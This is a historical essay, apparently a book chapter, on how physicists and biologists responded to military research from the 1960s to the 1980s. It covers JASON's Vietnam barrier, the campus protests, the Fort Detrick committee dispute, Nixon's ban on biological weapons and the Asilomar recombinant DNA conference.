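JASON dates from 1959. The Pentagon's research agency paid for it through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that worked for the government. Eugene Wigner, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were among JASON's senior advisers, and many of the group's members were younger professors from the leading physics departments. Members could choose their subjects from a list of problems the Pentagon offered, as Ienna and Turchetti explain in *JASON in Europe* (2023). Many chose missile defence. From 1964 members also studied guerrilla warfare, though only six of the forty or more reports they wrote in 1965 and 1966 clearly concerned Vietnam.

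American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965 without stopping the flow of men and supplies to the South. In *Igloo White*, Correll recounts that Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant, suggested in January 1966 a 160-mile barrier of minefields and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos. That spring George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, was meeting with colleagues from Harvard and MIT to look for ways to wind down the war. That summer they joined a JASON group for a study in Wellesley, Massachusetts.

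George Rathjens, who ran a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, wanted to help but doubted his own motives. He told Kistiakowsky that he had become "to a substantial degree an instrument for a policy" he opposed, and that the bombing had almost made him resign. He had stayed because he thought he might have more influence inside, but wondered if this was "just a rationalization for doing the easy thing". Kistiakowsky replied that he felt the same way about Vietnam and had little hope for the summer study, but knew of no better alternative.

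The scientists reported in August that the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed the barrier as an alternative. Seymour Deitchman, a specialist in limited war, recalls in *An Insider's Account* that he and five JASON members devised the basic scheme in one afternoon.

*Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) proposed two belts of mines and sensors, each about 100 kilometres long. One would stop people on foot near the demilitarised zone between North and South Vietnam. When someone stepped on a mine, acoustic sensors would pick up the explosion and signal to patrol aircraft, which would call in an air strike. The other would cover the roads through Laos, with sensors every mile or so to listen for trucks.

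The plan required about 20 million small mines and 10,000 cluster bombs a month. Each mine could blow off a foot, and each cluster bomb held roughly 600 bomblets filled with steel pellets. The system would cost about \$800 million a year.

Deitchman and colleagues argued that if the North could not send troops and supplies, the big battles in the South would shrink, "allowing the war to taper off". Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who helped install the barrier, later compared it to a perfect minefield, which hurts nobody because nobody tries to cross it. The planners were less optimistic and ordered enough bombs for 7,000 soldiers a month trying to get through, though they expected to need fewer if the barrier worked.

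They also warned that the North Vietnamese might find countermeasures within a few months. Robert Ginsburgh, an officer on the National Security Council staff, complained that the scientists would have been less enthusiastic if they had judged the barrier as strictly as they judged the bombing. He had a point, because their estimate of about a 30 per cent chance of destroying a moving target left out the countermeasures they expected. The scientists wanted the bombing to stop, and that was easier to argue for if they could offer an alternative.

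Freeman Dyson, a JASON member from Princeton, refused to work on the barrier because he thought its aims were illusory. He had been alarmed when a senior official suggested that it might be a good idea to "throw in a nuke now and then". In March 1967 he and three other physicists wrote a secret report against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Their motives were moral, but they gave only military reasons so that officials would trust the analysis. Dyson never found out whether anybody had read the report. President Johnson and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, were firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons, so JASON's later claim to have helped prevent their use is weak.

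### The barrier becomes an addition to the bombing

McNamara approved the barrier in September 1966 at a physicist's summer house on Cape Cod. Kistiakowsky agreed to be the project's senior scientific adviser only after McNamara assured him that he would try to use a successful barrier to end the bombing of the North. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, suspected that some of the barrier's supporters had the same aim, which he called "completely unrealistic thinking".

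The military never installed the full barrier. It dropped about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes from North Vietnam through Laos, and their signals went to a centre in Thailand where IBM computers helped pick targets. Reviews in the spring of 1968 found that almost half of the trucks the sensors reported had never been investigated. The military had spent more than \$55,000 for each vehicle it destroyed or damaged. The Pentagon also used the sensors in the battle of Khe Sanh and began adapting them for ground fighting in South Vietnam. Marvin Goldberger, who had chaired JASON's steering committee, later complained that the barrier had become an "add on, and not a substitute" for bombing.

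By the autumn of 1967, most of the scientists on Kistiakowsky's advisory committee were thinking of resigning, and several wanted to resign together. Kistiakowsky thought each of them should decide alone. With McNamara leaving, he had no one in the Pentagon to appeal to, and he announced his resignation to the committee on 13 January 1968. He sent about a hundred scientists a careful letter on Vietnam policy that only hinted at his resignation. About seventy wrote back in support, and many explained why they were staying in their own posts. He told one colleague that he had not become a "peacenik".

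A joint resignation would have embarrassed the government more, but it probably would not have stopped the work, because engineers from military laboratories and private companies had already taken over much of it. The academics had been hard to replace when the work depended on new ideas, but by 1968 the Pentagon no longer needed them.

The White House's own science advisers also struggled to be heard. In the spring of 1968, members of the President's Science Advisory Committee reported that more bombing of North Vietnam would achieve little, and made six technical suggestions for hitting targets more accurately. Officials welcomed the suggestions, but Johnson dismissed the finding, saying that he did not regard bombing "as a matter of science".

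### The research stoppage of 4 March 1969

MIT was an obvious place to protest against military research. The government paid for nearly 90 per cent of the research on campus, and MIT also ran two large laboratories that depended heavily on the Pentagon. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed missile guidance systems, and the Lincoln Laboratory worked on missile defence and on radar that could detect people moving under jungle foliage.

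A few physics graduate students proposed that scientists stop research for a day. They recruited well-known professors, including Victor Weisskopf, a Los Alamos veteran, and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The students and professors soon quarrelled over an open letter to Nixon's science adviser because many of the professors found its wording alienating. The students kept the original group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, while faculty members led by the physicist Herman Feshbach formed the Union of Concerned Scientists.

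The union's founding statement blamed scientists' weak response to the war on their divisions: a small group helped make government policy, a few eminent men had tried and mostly failed to change it from within, and the "concerned majority" had done nothing. The union hoped to bring that majority into politics. The students doubted that reasonable arguments were enough, because institutions promoted people who accepted things as they were. The students wanted MIT to stop taking Pentagon money, expel its officer-training programme and convert its special laboratories to civilian work.

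MIT cancelled classes that day, which made it hard to call the event a strike. About 50,000 students protested at more than fifty universities, but work continued in most of MIT's laboratories. In response, scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois announced a sixteen-hour "work-in".

The day's speakers disagreed widely. Weisskopf argued that advisers inside government and critics outside it were working towards the same end, though each group was likely to distrust the other. Chomsky urged scientists to refuse to build missile defences and to organise others to do the same. William McMillan, a chemist who had spent two years in Vietnam as Westmoreland's science adviser, thought academic scientists were doing too little for the war. He asked where this generation's Oppenheimers were and listed projects that could reduce casualties, such as better mine detection.

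MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory had already shown that a laboratory could move away from military work. In 1966 all of its \$300,000 in research contracts came from the Pentagon. Its staff decided to look for work on pollution, desalination and medicine. By 1969 the laboratory's outside funding had doubled, and only 35 per cent of it came from defence.

MIT's large laboratories were harder to change. A university panel reviewed them that spring, and MIT eventually gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which became independent and kept designing missile guidance systems. The protests had reduced MIT's part in weapons work but not the total amount. Bridger concludes that removing such laboratories from elite campuses helped move weapons research to less prestigious universities and private firms.

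### The American Physical Society and Science for the People

In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, sent the American Physical Society's magazine, *Physics Today*, a letter opposing scientists' involvement in weapons work. The editors refused to print it. He then proposed an amendment to the society's constitution that would have let members debate political questions, including the war. The society's president that year was Charles Townes, one of JASON's senior advisers.

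The amendment failed, but the argument continued in the magazine. At the society's New York meeting in 1969, some members proposed a division on the problems of physics and society. The society instead created a Forum on Physics and Society, a smaller unit with fewer privileges. The forum gave Schwartz and his allies a place to discuss the war, though Ienna and Turchetti write that radicals soon had less and less room in it.

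In 1969 Schwartz also helped found Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, better known by the name of its magazine, *Science for the People*. Its members rejected the idea, common among older physicists, that each scientist should consult his own conscience about weapons work. They thought the military's money and the profession's institutions shaped research whatever individuals intended. The Union of Concerned Scientists hoped to change government policy with expert criticism, while Science for the People wanted scientists to stop working for the military and use their skills to help protest movements. Some of its allies went further and sent technical help to scientists in North Vietnam.

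### Europe in the summer of 1972

JASON's part in the war became widely known in 1971, when *The New York Times* published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of American policy in Vietnam. The papers described the barrier and quoted the numbers of mines and cluster bombs it needed.

The French physicist Jean-Pierre Vigier and the Italian physicist Marcello Cini already knew a good deal about cluster bombs from examining weapons for the unofficial war crimes tribunal that Russell set up in 1966. Cini had filled a notebook in Vietnam with calculations of how the bombs scattered their steel pellets. Vigier told the tribunal that such bombs could not destroy concrete or steel and were "mainly designed to kill people". The tribunal found the United States guilty of genocide. Critics called its verdicts biased, but the physicists had studied the weapons firsthand. Five years later,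 they learned that some of the best-known physicists had recommended using thousands of similar bombs.

Murray Gell-Mann, who had won the Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles and co-written the barrier report, came to the Collège de France in Paris on 13 June 1972 to lecture on quarks. Members of a group from the university at Orsay were waiting for him, and asked how he could worry about pollution in America and ignore 26 million bomb craters in Vietnam. They also asked him to condemn the bombing of North Vietnam's dikes. He replied, "I am not free to answer." Nineteen minutes after he arrived, he had to leave the hall. *European Confrontation Spoils Jason’s Summer Vacation* (Weinrub, 1972) includes the group's leaflet and a translation of *Le Monde*'s account. According to the leaflet, the group ushered him into the street, while *Le Monde* reported that he collected his notes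 and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room.

The leaflet had solid evidence against Gell-Mann, since the barrier report carried his name. Its evidence against Townes, an inventor of the laser, was weaker. The group blamed him for not disowning laser-guided bombs and said it could not rule out that he had encouraged them.

In July Gell-Mann and John Wheeler met a tense reception at a summer school in Sicily. At another summer school, in Cargèse on Corsica, twenty of the thirty students present signed a protest against scientists' work for JASON. Before Sidney Drell of Stanford gave his first lecture on 24 July, students wrote on the blackboards that they would not let "the war professor" talk about pure physics until he had denounced his part in JASON and publicly condemned American war crimes. When one of them began to read out the protest, Drell left. The director called the demand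 a violation of academic freedom and closed the school a week early. Most of the students then complained that the director had been authoritarian and that they had still had no discussion. Drell also had to cancel a lecture in Rome.

Participants in an August summer school at Varenna, in northern Italy, chose a milder method. Almost all of them signed a statement condemning scientists who had willingly taken part in the war and calling for a complete American withdrawal. The signatories included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. Participants also persuaded the organisers to give up a NATO grant. That September, supporters circulated the statement at a conference of 700 to 800 physicists in Batavia, Illinois, and collected 21 signatures, mostly from Europeans. Weinrub suggested that Americans declined to sign because they feared JASON's influential members or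 advised the government themselves, though some may have disagreed with the statement.

The protests became violent in Trieste in September, at a meeting for the physicist Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday. The organisers had refused to reconsider their invitations to Wigner and Wheeler. Students and scientists occupied the main lecture hall, and when the organisers tried to move the meeting to another building with armed guards, protesters fought with police.

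### The physicists' replies

Secrecy made it hard for JASON's members to defend themselves. The Pentagon Papers had revealed the title of Dyson's report, "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia", but not its contents, so readers could easily assume that JASON had recommended using such weapons. One member broke security rules to tell *Science* that the report gave all the reasons against using them.

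The editor of *Physics Today* declined to print the Varenna statement but invited a letter, which Cini, the French physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond and three colleagues wrote. They argued that neither helping with arms control nor publicly opposing the war excused anyone for recommending cluster bombs. They also thought JASON's influence was an illusion, since the bombing was still killing the people of Vietnam. Drell accused the writers of demanding "political and moral purification". Dyson thought they deserved a reasoned answer, and said he was proud of his advice against nuclear weapons.

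In private letters, Bethe pointed to his years of work for a nuclear test ban and objected to a comparison between JASON's members and wartime collaborators with the Nazis. Goldberger blamed the military for misusing the barrier. The French physicist Alfred Kastler asked the Orsay group whether they would also boycott a meeting with Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb. But Sakharov had since publicly turned against the arms race, and the protesters wanted a public change of position from JASON too.

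In December 1972 the Berkeley chapter of Science for the People published a forty-page pamphlet that named JASON's members and answered their usual excuses. Members said that officials often ignored their advice, and the chapter replied that they had meant it to be followed. They also said that worse scientists would take their place, but the chapter objected that JASON questioned only the means of American policy, never its aims. The chapter thought it arrogant to leave a decision that could kill thousands of people to an adviser's private conscience. Harold Lewis, a former JASON chairman, protested that publishing the names had exposed members to harassment, including anonymous threats to children. Schwartz and a colleague replied that the killing in Asia justified it.

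The protesters were right about the barrier's results. It killed people without replacing the bombing, and its designers could not hold McNamara to his word. The protesters had less reason to think that shaming JASON would help the Vietnamese. The Pentagon had approved the barrier six years earlier, and the people whose lectures they disrupted had already lost control of it. Ienna and Turchetti credit the Russell Tribunal with adding to European governments' opposition to the war, which gives it a better claim to influence than the 1972 protests.

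### Access, members and survival

The President's Science Advisory Committee lost the most, as Nixon abolished it in 1973, after his re-election. He had little patience with advisers who opposed him in public. Early in his presidency he had turned down the chemist Franklin Long as head of the National Science Foundation because Long was against missile defence. Several committee members criticised Nixon's missile-defence system, and Garwin, also a member, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971.

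The members of Nixon's science advisory committee lost their posts because they disagreed with him, not because of a quarrel among scientists, and one of the main disputes was about a civilian aircraft. Student protesters had attacked the same advisers for being too close to the government, so the committee had few defenders on the left when Nixon turned against it. Later advisers were less independent, and more of them came from the military and industry.

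JASON lost members but kept working for the Pentagon. The science writer Ann Finkbeiner estimates that as many as nine people resigned after the barrier failed. Ten who had attended the 1967 summer session stayed away in 1968, and the steering committee raised the pay in response. The astronomer Edwin Salpeter resigned in 1970 after the American invasion of Cambodia. The protests may have helped to hold the remaining members together. In 1972 demonstrators occupied Columbia's physics building for four days. Malvin Ruderman, a JASON member at Columbia, said it was impossible to resign under such tactics and "nothing could be better designed to draw us together". JASON left the Institute for Defense Analyses for the Stanford Research Institute in 1973 and recruited new members. Decades later it was still writing classified reports for the Pentagon, along with studies of subjects such as climate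 change.

The Union of Concerned Scientists also lasted. In March 1969 it had roughly 300 members, a third of them at MIT. It soon took up the safety of nuclear reactors and grew into a national organisation with a professional staff. Henry Kendall, a founder and its long-serving chairman, was an MIT physicist who had been present when Deitchman's group devised the barrier. In 1972 the Orsay group still included him on its poster of "war professors". Kendall's career shows that the two camps overlapped, and that someone who had advised the Pentagon could become an effective outside critic.

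Science for the People never had access to officials and did not want it. It moved on to other subjects, including genetic engineering, and closed in 1989. Activists revived it after a conference in Massachusetts in 2014.

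## Biologists, biological weapons and the Asilomar conference, from 1967

While physicists were quarrelling over JASON, American microbiologists were arguing about a much weaker group of advisers. Since 1955 their main professional body, the American Society for Microbiology, had appointed a committee to advise the Army on biological weapons. The Army had asked for the committee, according to the society's *President's Message* (1967), a column in a branch newsletter. The society's president chose the members, who needed security clearances, after talking to the technical director of Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland.

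The laboratory and the society had been close since the Second World War. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021) found that half of the society's presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection to biological weapons research during their careers. The president in 1966, Riley Housewright, was Detrick's scientific director. But the society had grown from about 2,000 members in 1943 to 12,000 in 1968, and many of the newer members had no ties to the laboratory and no particular reason to defend it.

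### The dispute over the Fort Detrick committee

In January 1967 Elinor Langer, a reporter for *Science*, described the committee in two articles on chemical and biological weapons. The society had never hidden the committee, but many members first learned of it from the articles. Alvin Clark of Berkeley, president of the Northern California branch, asked in the branch newsletter whether the committee implied a moral commitment to biological warfare. He invited Housewright to join a panel on the subject and suggested that the moral questions might involve the Nuremberg trials. Housewright told a colleague that he saw no purpose in sending a "sacrificial goat" to face people with fixed opinions.

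At the society's annual meeting in New York that May, a group led by Issar Smith of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine circulated a petition against biological weapons research. The group named the committee's members in the petition and asked the society to dissolve the committee. It forced a vote and lost. One of the committee's defenders later remembered the count as roughly 300 to 30.

Clark finally held his meeting in November. A retired general, J. H. Rothschild, argued that germ weapons were more humane than bullets and bombs. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, called biological warfare "inherently a suicidal activity". The committee's new chairman, James Moulder, also spoke. Clark and other branch officers then drafted a resolution asking the national society to replace the committee with one that was open to any qualified member and published its conclusions.

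About 50 of the branch's 250 members debated the resolution on 9 December. Opponents moved to send it to a study group, and the vote was tied at 19 to 19. The acting chairman broke the tie in the opponents' favour. Then the secretary-treasurer announced that he had not voted because he was counting hands, and the motion failed by 20 to 19. The members agreed to vote on the resolution by post.

The ballot papers from the Northern California branch of the American Society for Microbiology set out both sides' arguments. Clark, Lederberg and eight others objected that Detrick's scientific director could veto appointments and that the committee kept its conclusions secret from the members it represented. They also asked what the society's legal position would be if it advised the armies of Mexico and Brazil, where it had branches, on germ warfare. They might have accepted all this if the committee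 had been important, but it met once a year, learned about the research piecemeal and gave advice that the Army could ignore. They believed that dissolving it would "in no way affect the biological warfare effort".

R. L. Dimmick, who described himself as mainly a pacifist, wrote the case against the resolution. He agreed with much of it but thought a scientific society should not commit its members to an ethical position by majority vote. He asked whether they would object to a similar committee advising the Department of the Interior. He also expected the Pentagon to take the resolution as a hostile act and refuse to cooperate with the new committee, leaving it little more than a "propaganda platform". Another opponent, Larry Sacks, doubted that the Army was exploiting the society's good name, since so many members had never heard of the committee.

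By then the advisory committee had met at Detrick, in late November, and unanimously recommended its own dissolution, though its members had different reasons. Moulder thought a scientific society should not keep a standing committee for any government agency. Joe Wilson and Erling Ordal supported Detrick's work but thought the committee had become useless to it. The committee had once advised the head of the Army's Chemical Corps, but a reorganisation had since moved it several levels down. Salvador Luria, the molecular biologist who was about to become the society's president, opposed biological weapons altogether.

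These people could act together as long as they didn't have to agree on a reason. The society's leaders accepted the recommendation in May 1968, but Luria then praised it in his presidential address as an ethical stand against secret military research, and nobody applauded. The next day Merrill Snyder, a defender of Detrick from the Maryland branch, told the business meeting that he had been assured that moral issues had nothing to do with the decision. Another member pointed out that Detrick had helped the careers of many people in the room. Members voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back.

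Luria apologised and said that he had spoken only for himself. That summer he put the question to the society's council by post, and he and his allies now argued only about what was good for the society. The council confirmed the dissolution. A different group had voted in May, so the change of argument may not fully explain the different result. But Robert Hungate, a microbiologist at Davis, thought much of the opposition came from members who believed the society was condemning Detrick's work.

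The scientists who wanted to end all cooperation with Detrick had more effect outside the committee. In the spring of 1968, 16 of the 20 speakers invited to a symposium for the laboratory's twenty-fifth anniversary withdrew after protests by colleagues in New York. One of them was Herbert Boyer, who had signed the statement in favour of Clark's resolution. Detrick held the symposium with substitutes. At the society's 1969 meeting David Baltimore, Alice Huang and Richard Novick set up tables to protest against biological weapons research in general. They estimated that more than 400 people came to hear Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who had become a leading critic of the weapons.

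Meselson was not a member of the society, and its leaders were annoyed that the protesters had added him at the last minute, but they let him speak. Huang wrote afterwards that a radical caucus now seemed unnecessary. The society therefore avoided the kind of split that had produced rival groups of physicists, and Huang became its president in 1988.

### The petition and Nixon's decision

Meselson had also been campaigning in Washington. In September 1966 he and other scientists began a petition to President Johnson, which they delivered on 14 February 1967. Their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), reported more than 5,000 signatures, including 17 from Nobel laureates. The scientists asked for a clear policy of never using gas or germ weapons first, and for a high-level study of how to strengthen international restraints. They also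 wanted the United States to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war.

Vietnam gave the petition much of its urgency. American forces were using riot gas and crop-killing chemicals there on a large scale, and the petitioners thought that using any chemical or biological weapon weakened the barriers against using the others. Three of the four scientists who took the petition to the White House were from Harvard, including Meselson and the biochemist John Edsall, according to Kramer's *Harvard Crimson* article *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*.

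Johnson did not change the policy. Meselson had better access under Nixon because he knew the new national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, from Harvard. On 30 April 1969 Meselson briefed senators in a closed session, according to the introduction to his *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. The National Security Council then spent six months reviewing chemical and biological weapons and concluded that the biological ones gave the United States no compelling military advantage. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the country would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. Some months later he ended military work on toxins, the poisons that living things produce. *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Statecraft's interview with Meselson, credits him alone with the toxin decision.

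It is harder to say how much the scientists contributed to the first. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American programme, Jonathan Tucker suggests that officials may have worried that poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. If so, it made sense to tell the world that the weapons were not worth having. He also thinks criticism of the use of herbicides in Vietnam probably played a part. Vogel concludes that Nixon's officials saw biological weapons research as politically embarrassing and of little military benefit.

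Both parts of Vogel's explanation seem necessary. Scientists had protested against nuclear weapons for longer and in greater numbers, yet no president had given those up. The petitioners and protesters made biological weapons embarrassing, but their campaign succeeded because the armed forces could do without the weapons. Meselson could also put his case to Kissinger's staff in terms of American security, an advantage few protesters had.

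Detrick's supporters in the society lost most of their influence over the debate on biological weapons. They had avoided public discussion for twenty years, so journalists and diplomats turned to biologists such as Meselson and Lederberg, whom many microbiologists did not consider part of their field. After Nixon's announcement, the society's leaders lobbied to save the laboratory, which had nearly 1,500 employees. Much of it went to the National Cancer Institute in 1972, after heavy staff cuts. Housewright was still bitter in the early 1980s, when he wrote that Meselson had "made a career posing as an expert" on biological warfare.

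Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It allows research for defence and other peaceful purposes, and has no inspection system to check compliance.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. A bacterium that receives it copies the new genes whenever it divides, and may produce something it could not make before, such as human insulin.

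The first fears were about accidents. Most laboratories used a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that biologists generally believed could no longer live outside the laboratory. *Asilomar Case Summary*, a teaching case, recounts that when some researchers proposed giving this strain genes from viruses, microbiologists worried that it might come into contact with *E. coli* in the intestines and make people ill.

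In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and including David Baltimore, published a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone the two kinds of experiment that worried the group most until the hazards had been assessed. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

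Baltimore and Boyer both signed this letter. Baltimore had protested against biological weapons research in 1969, and Boyer had pulled out of the Detrick symposium in 1968. Lederberg had warned newspaper readers about the danger for several years, including in a 1968 *Washington Post* column headed "Swift Biological Advance Can Be Bent to Genocide". The people who led the pause had therefore heard the argument that new biology could produce new weapons, and some had made it themselves.

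### What the Asilomar organisers left out

The conference that Berg's group had called for took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 155 people attended: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and others picked by the session chairmen.

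Four of the five subjects on the programme were technical, covering bacteria, viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The fifth covered ethical and legal questions, and none concerned weapons. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*, a summary of Cobb's article, the organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare, but ruled out discussing it because they feared an alarmed overreaction. They justified this by saying that the 1972 convention already covered the matter.

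The Emerald treats this reason as a pretext, but Baltimore later remembered it as a real belief. "We believed, somewhat naively, that there was a treaty that everyone held to," he said (quoted in Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*). Both may be true, since people tend not to question convenient beliefs. But the convention was weak support for a decision made in February 1975, because it did not come into force until 26 March, a month after the conference ended.

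The organisers also had reason to hurry. According to Michigan Public (2025), lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they didn't regulate themselves, people who knew less about the subject and cared less about research would. Weapons would have given Congress a strong reason to intervene.

The participants also did not discuss money. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied for a patent on the basic technique. Berg had no share in the invention but knew about the application. He kept quiet because mentioning it would have made it look as if the scientists wanted safety rules only so that they could go back to work and get rich. The patent eventually earned about \$255 million.

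The participants disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were, even though weapons were not on the agenda. The organisers drafted a statement on the third night, and on the last day the participants debated each section and voted by show of hands. Almost everyone accepted its main conclusion, that most of the research could go ahead if laboratories took suitable precautions.

The final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with a level of containment. The least risky experiments required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing a laboratory coat and not eating at the bench. The most risky needed air locks, showers at the exit and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Researchers were also to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive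 outside the laboratory. The organisers expected to relax or tighten these rules as they learned more.

Berg and colleagues asked scientists to put off three kinds of experiment: cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made something harmful. A weapons designer might have chosen much the same experiments. But the reason given for the delay was that existing laboratories could not contain the experiments safely, and that reason no longer applies once somebody builds a better laboratory. Using weakened bacteria also offers no protection against someone who wants the germs to survive.

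Much of the equipment for safe containment came from the weapons programme. Vogel traces the cabinets, air systems and working rules that civilian laboratories were adopting in the 1970s to Detrick's safety division, which had developed them to protect its staff and keep its germs from escaping. An army with a secret weapons laboratory could therefore have followed most of the Asilomar rules without changing its plans.

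The summary statement does not mention weapons or the convention. The Emerald reports that an accompanying statement did refer to biological warfare, but weakly and with large loopholes.

The best-known outside objection was an open letter to the conference from the Boston genetics group of Science for the People, a radical organisation that grew out of physicists' protests over Vietnam. The group argued that scientists who stood to gain from the research should not write the rules alone, and that laboratory workers and the public should have a say. Its complaint was more about who was making the decision than about weapons. It had little chance of widening the discussion, because the organisers controlled the invitations and the programme.

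### The Soviet programme

Three of the foreign participants at Asilomar came from the Soviet Union. They had good international reputations and concealed their links to their country's biological weapons work. The Soviet government had been hostile to genetics for decades, and by the early 1970s its molecular biologists were far behind those in the West. The Emerald's summary describes a bargain in which these biologists would help make weapons in return for much more money for their laboratories. At Asilomar, the three visitors encouraged the Americans to think that Soviet biology was backward, and nobody seems to have suspected otherwise.

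The Soviet Union had signed the convention and was one of its depositary governments. In the spring of 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that news of the accident reached the West that autumn despite the KGB's efforts to suppress it. Western intelligence agencies had not known that the Soviets were making material for biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson found this explanation plausible for years, until he led a team to the city in the 1990s and showed that the anthrax had come through the air from the plant.

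Some accounts of the programme have been too lurid. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, notes the standard 900-page history's finding that the Soviets never completed a system for delivering germs by intercontinental missile. The historians could not establish why the Soviet government wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

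### Was it right to leave weapons out?

The Fort Detrick dispute is the best argument for the organisers' decision to leave weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. In 1968 a coalition of microbiologists agreed to end the advisory committee, but the agreement broke down when Luria said openly that the issue was a moral one, and a large majority voted to bring the committee back. A debate on weapons at Asilomar could easily have gone the same way. It would have set people who took military grants against people who refused them, and Americans against Russians. There was no time to settle these disputes before agreeing on safety rules, because scientists had stopped their experiments voluntarily and would not have held off indefinitely. In only three and a half days, the organisers got an agreement that the National Institutes of Health soon turned into conditions for its research grants and that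 influenced rules in many other countries.

A discussion of weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet visitors could not have spoken honestly and had no power to cancel it. Participants could have asked their own governments to add inspections to the convention, but Soviet leaders had always resisted letting foreigners inspect their military sites.

Jacobsen thinks the scientists should have discussed biological warfare anyway, and calls their trust in the convention wishful thinking. Her criticism of that trust is well founded, because the convention had no means of checking whether countries complied. The participants understood the new technique better than any diplomat did, but they relied on the convention to prevent deliberate misuse. A warning from them would have been hard for Western governments to ignore, and might have led intelligence agencies to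 look more closely at Soviet biology before 1979.

Leaving out weapons is easier to defend for the four days at Asilomar than for the years afterwards. Berg said much later, "We focused on the science." He and his colleagues recommended annual workshops to reassess the hazards of accidents, and could also have recommended a separate meeting on weapons. Their statement became the model for later regulation, which continued to treat the danger as accidental escape from a laboratory.

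### Weapons return to the agenda

The question came back in the early 1980s, when the Pentagon was spending more on recombinant DNA research that it described as defensive. In 1982 Novick, one of the organisers of the 1969 protest, and Richard Goldstein of Harvard Medical School asked the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which oversaw the government's safety guidelines, to add a ban on using the technique to make biological weapons. The committee refused, largely on the ground that the 1972 convention already banned this.

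This answer was less convincing than in 1975 because American officials were now publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. A ban in the guidelines would have given American researchers a rule to cite if asked to do such work, and made it a little harder for the Pentagon to stretch the meaning of "defensive", though it would not have affected Soviet laboratories.

Opponents of the research then tried a pledge. The Committee for Responsible Genetics, whose founders included veterans of Science for the People, asked biologists and chemists to promise not to engage knowingly in research or teaching that would further the development of chemical and biological weapons. It was hard to say whether the pledge covered defensive research. Someone developing a vaccine with Army money could say the work protected people, while a stricter signer might reply that an army planning to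 use a germ would first want to vaccinate its own soldiers.

The same group had more success with Congress. Francis Boyle, a law professor at the University of Illinois, drafted a bill for the group that became the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, although President George H. W. Bush did not sign it until May 1990. The act made it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a penalty of up to life in prison, but exempted protective and other peaceful work. The convention required its members to enforce the ban within their own borders, and the United States took fifteen years to pass a law that fully did so. The campaigners won by asking Congress to carry out a promise the government had already made, which was much easier than persuading it to give up a programme.

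Other scientists tried private talks of the kind Pugwash had pioneered. In October 1986 Lederberg led an American delegation to Moscow to discuss biological weapons with Soviet colleagues and look for ways to build trust. They met at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had helped persuade Soviet leaders in the early 1970s to use the new biology for weapons. Private talks with well-connected scientists had helped spread the case against missile defence, but some of the best-connected Soviet scientists were keeping their country's biological weapons programme secret.

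The convention still has no way to check compliance. Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say* reports that in 2019 American defence officials raised concerns with their Chinese counterparts about experiments with marine neurotoxins in Chinese military laboratories. The officials could only ask for reassurance because the convention has no inspectors.

In February 2025 scientists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the conference. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told Michigan Public that he kept hearing echoes of the 1975 discussions when people talked about worrying research to come. But this time the organisers made pathogen research and biological weapons one of five main themes, and they invited many more people from outside the laboratory. The participants wrote a series of separate appeals instead of voting on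 one set of rules. No research was on hold until they agreed, so they could argue about weapons without putting anything else at risk.

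## The boycott of missile-defence research, 1983–1993

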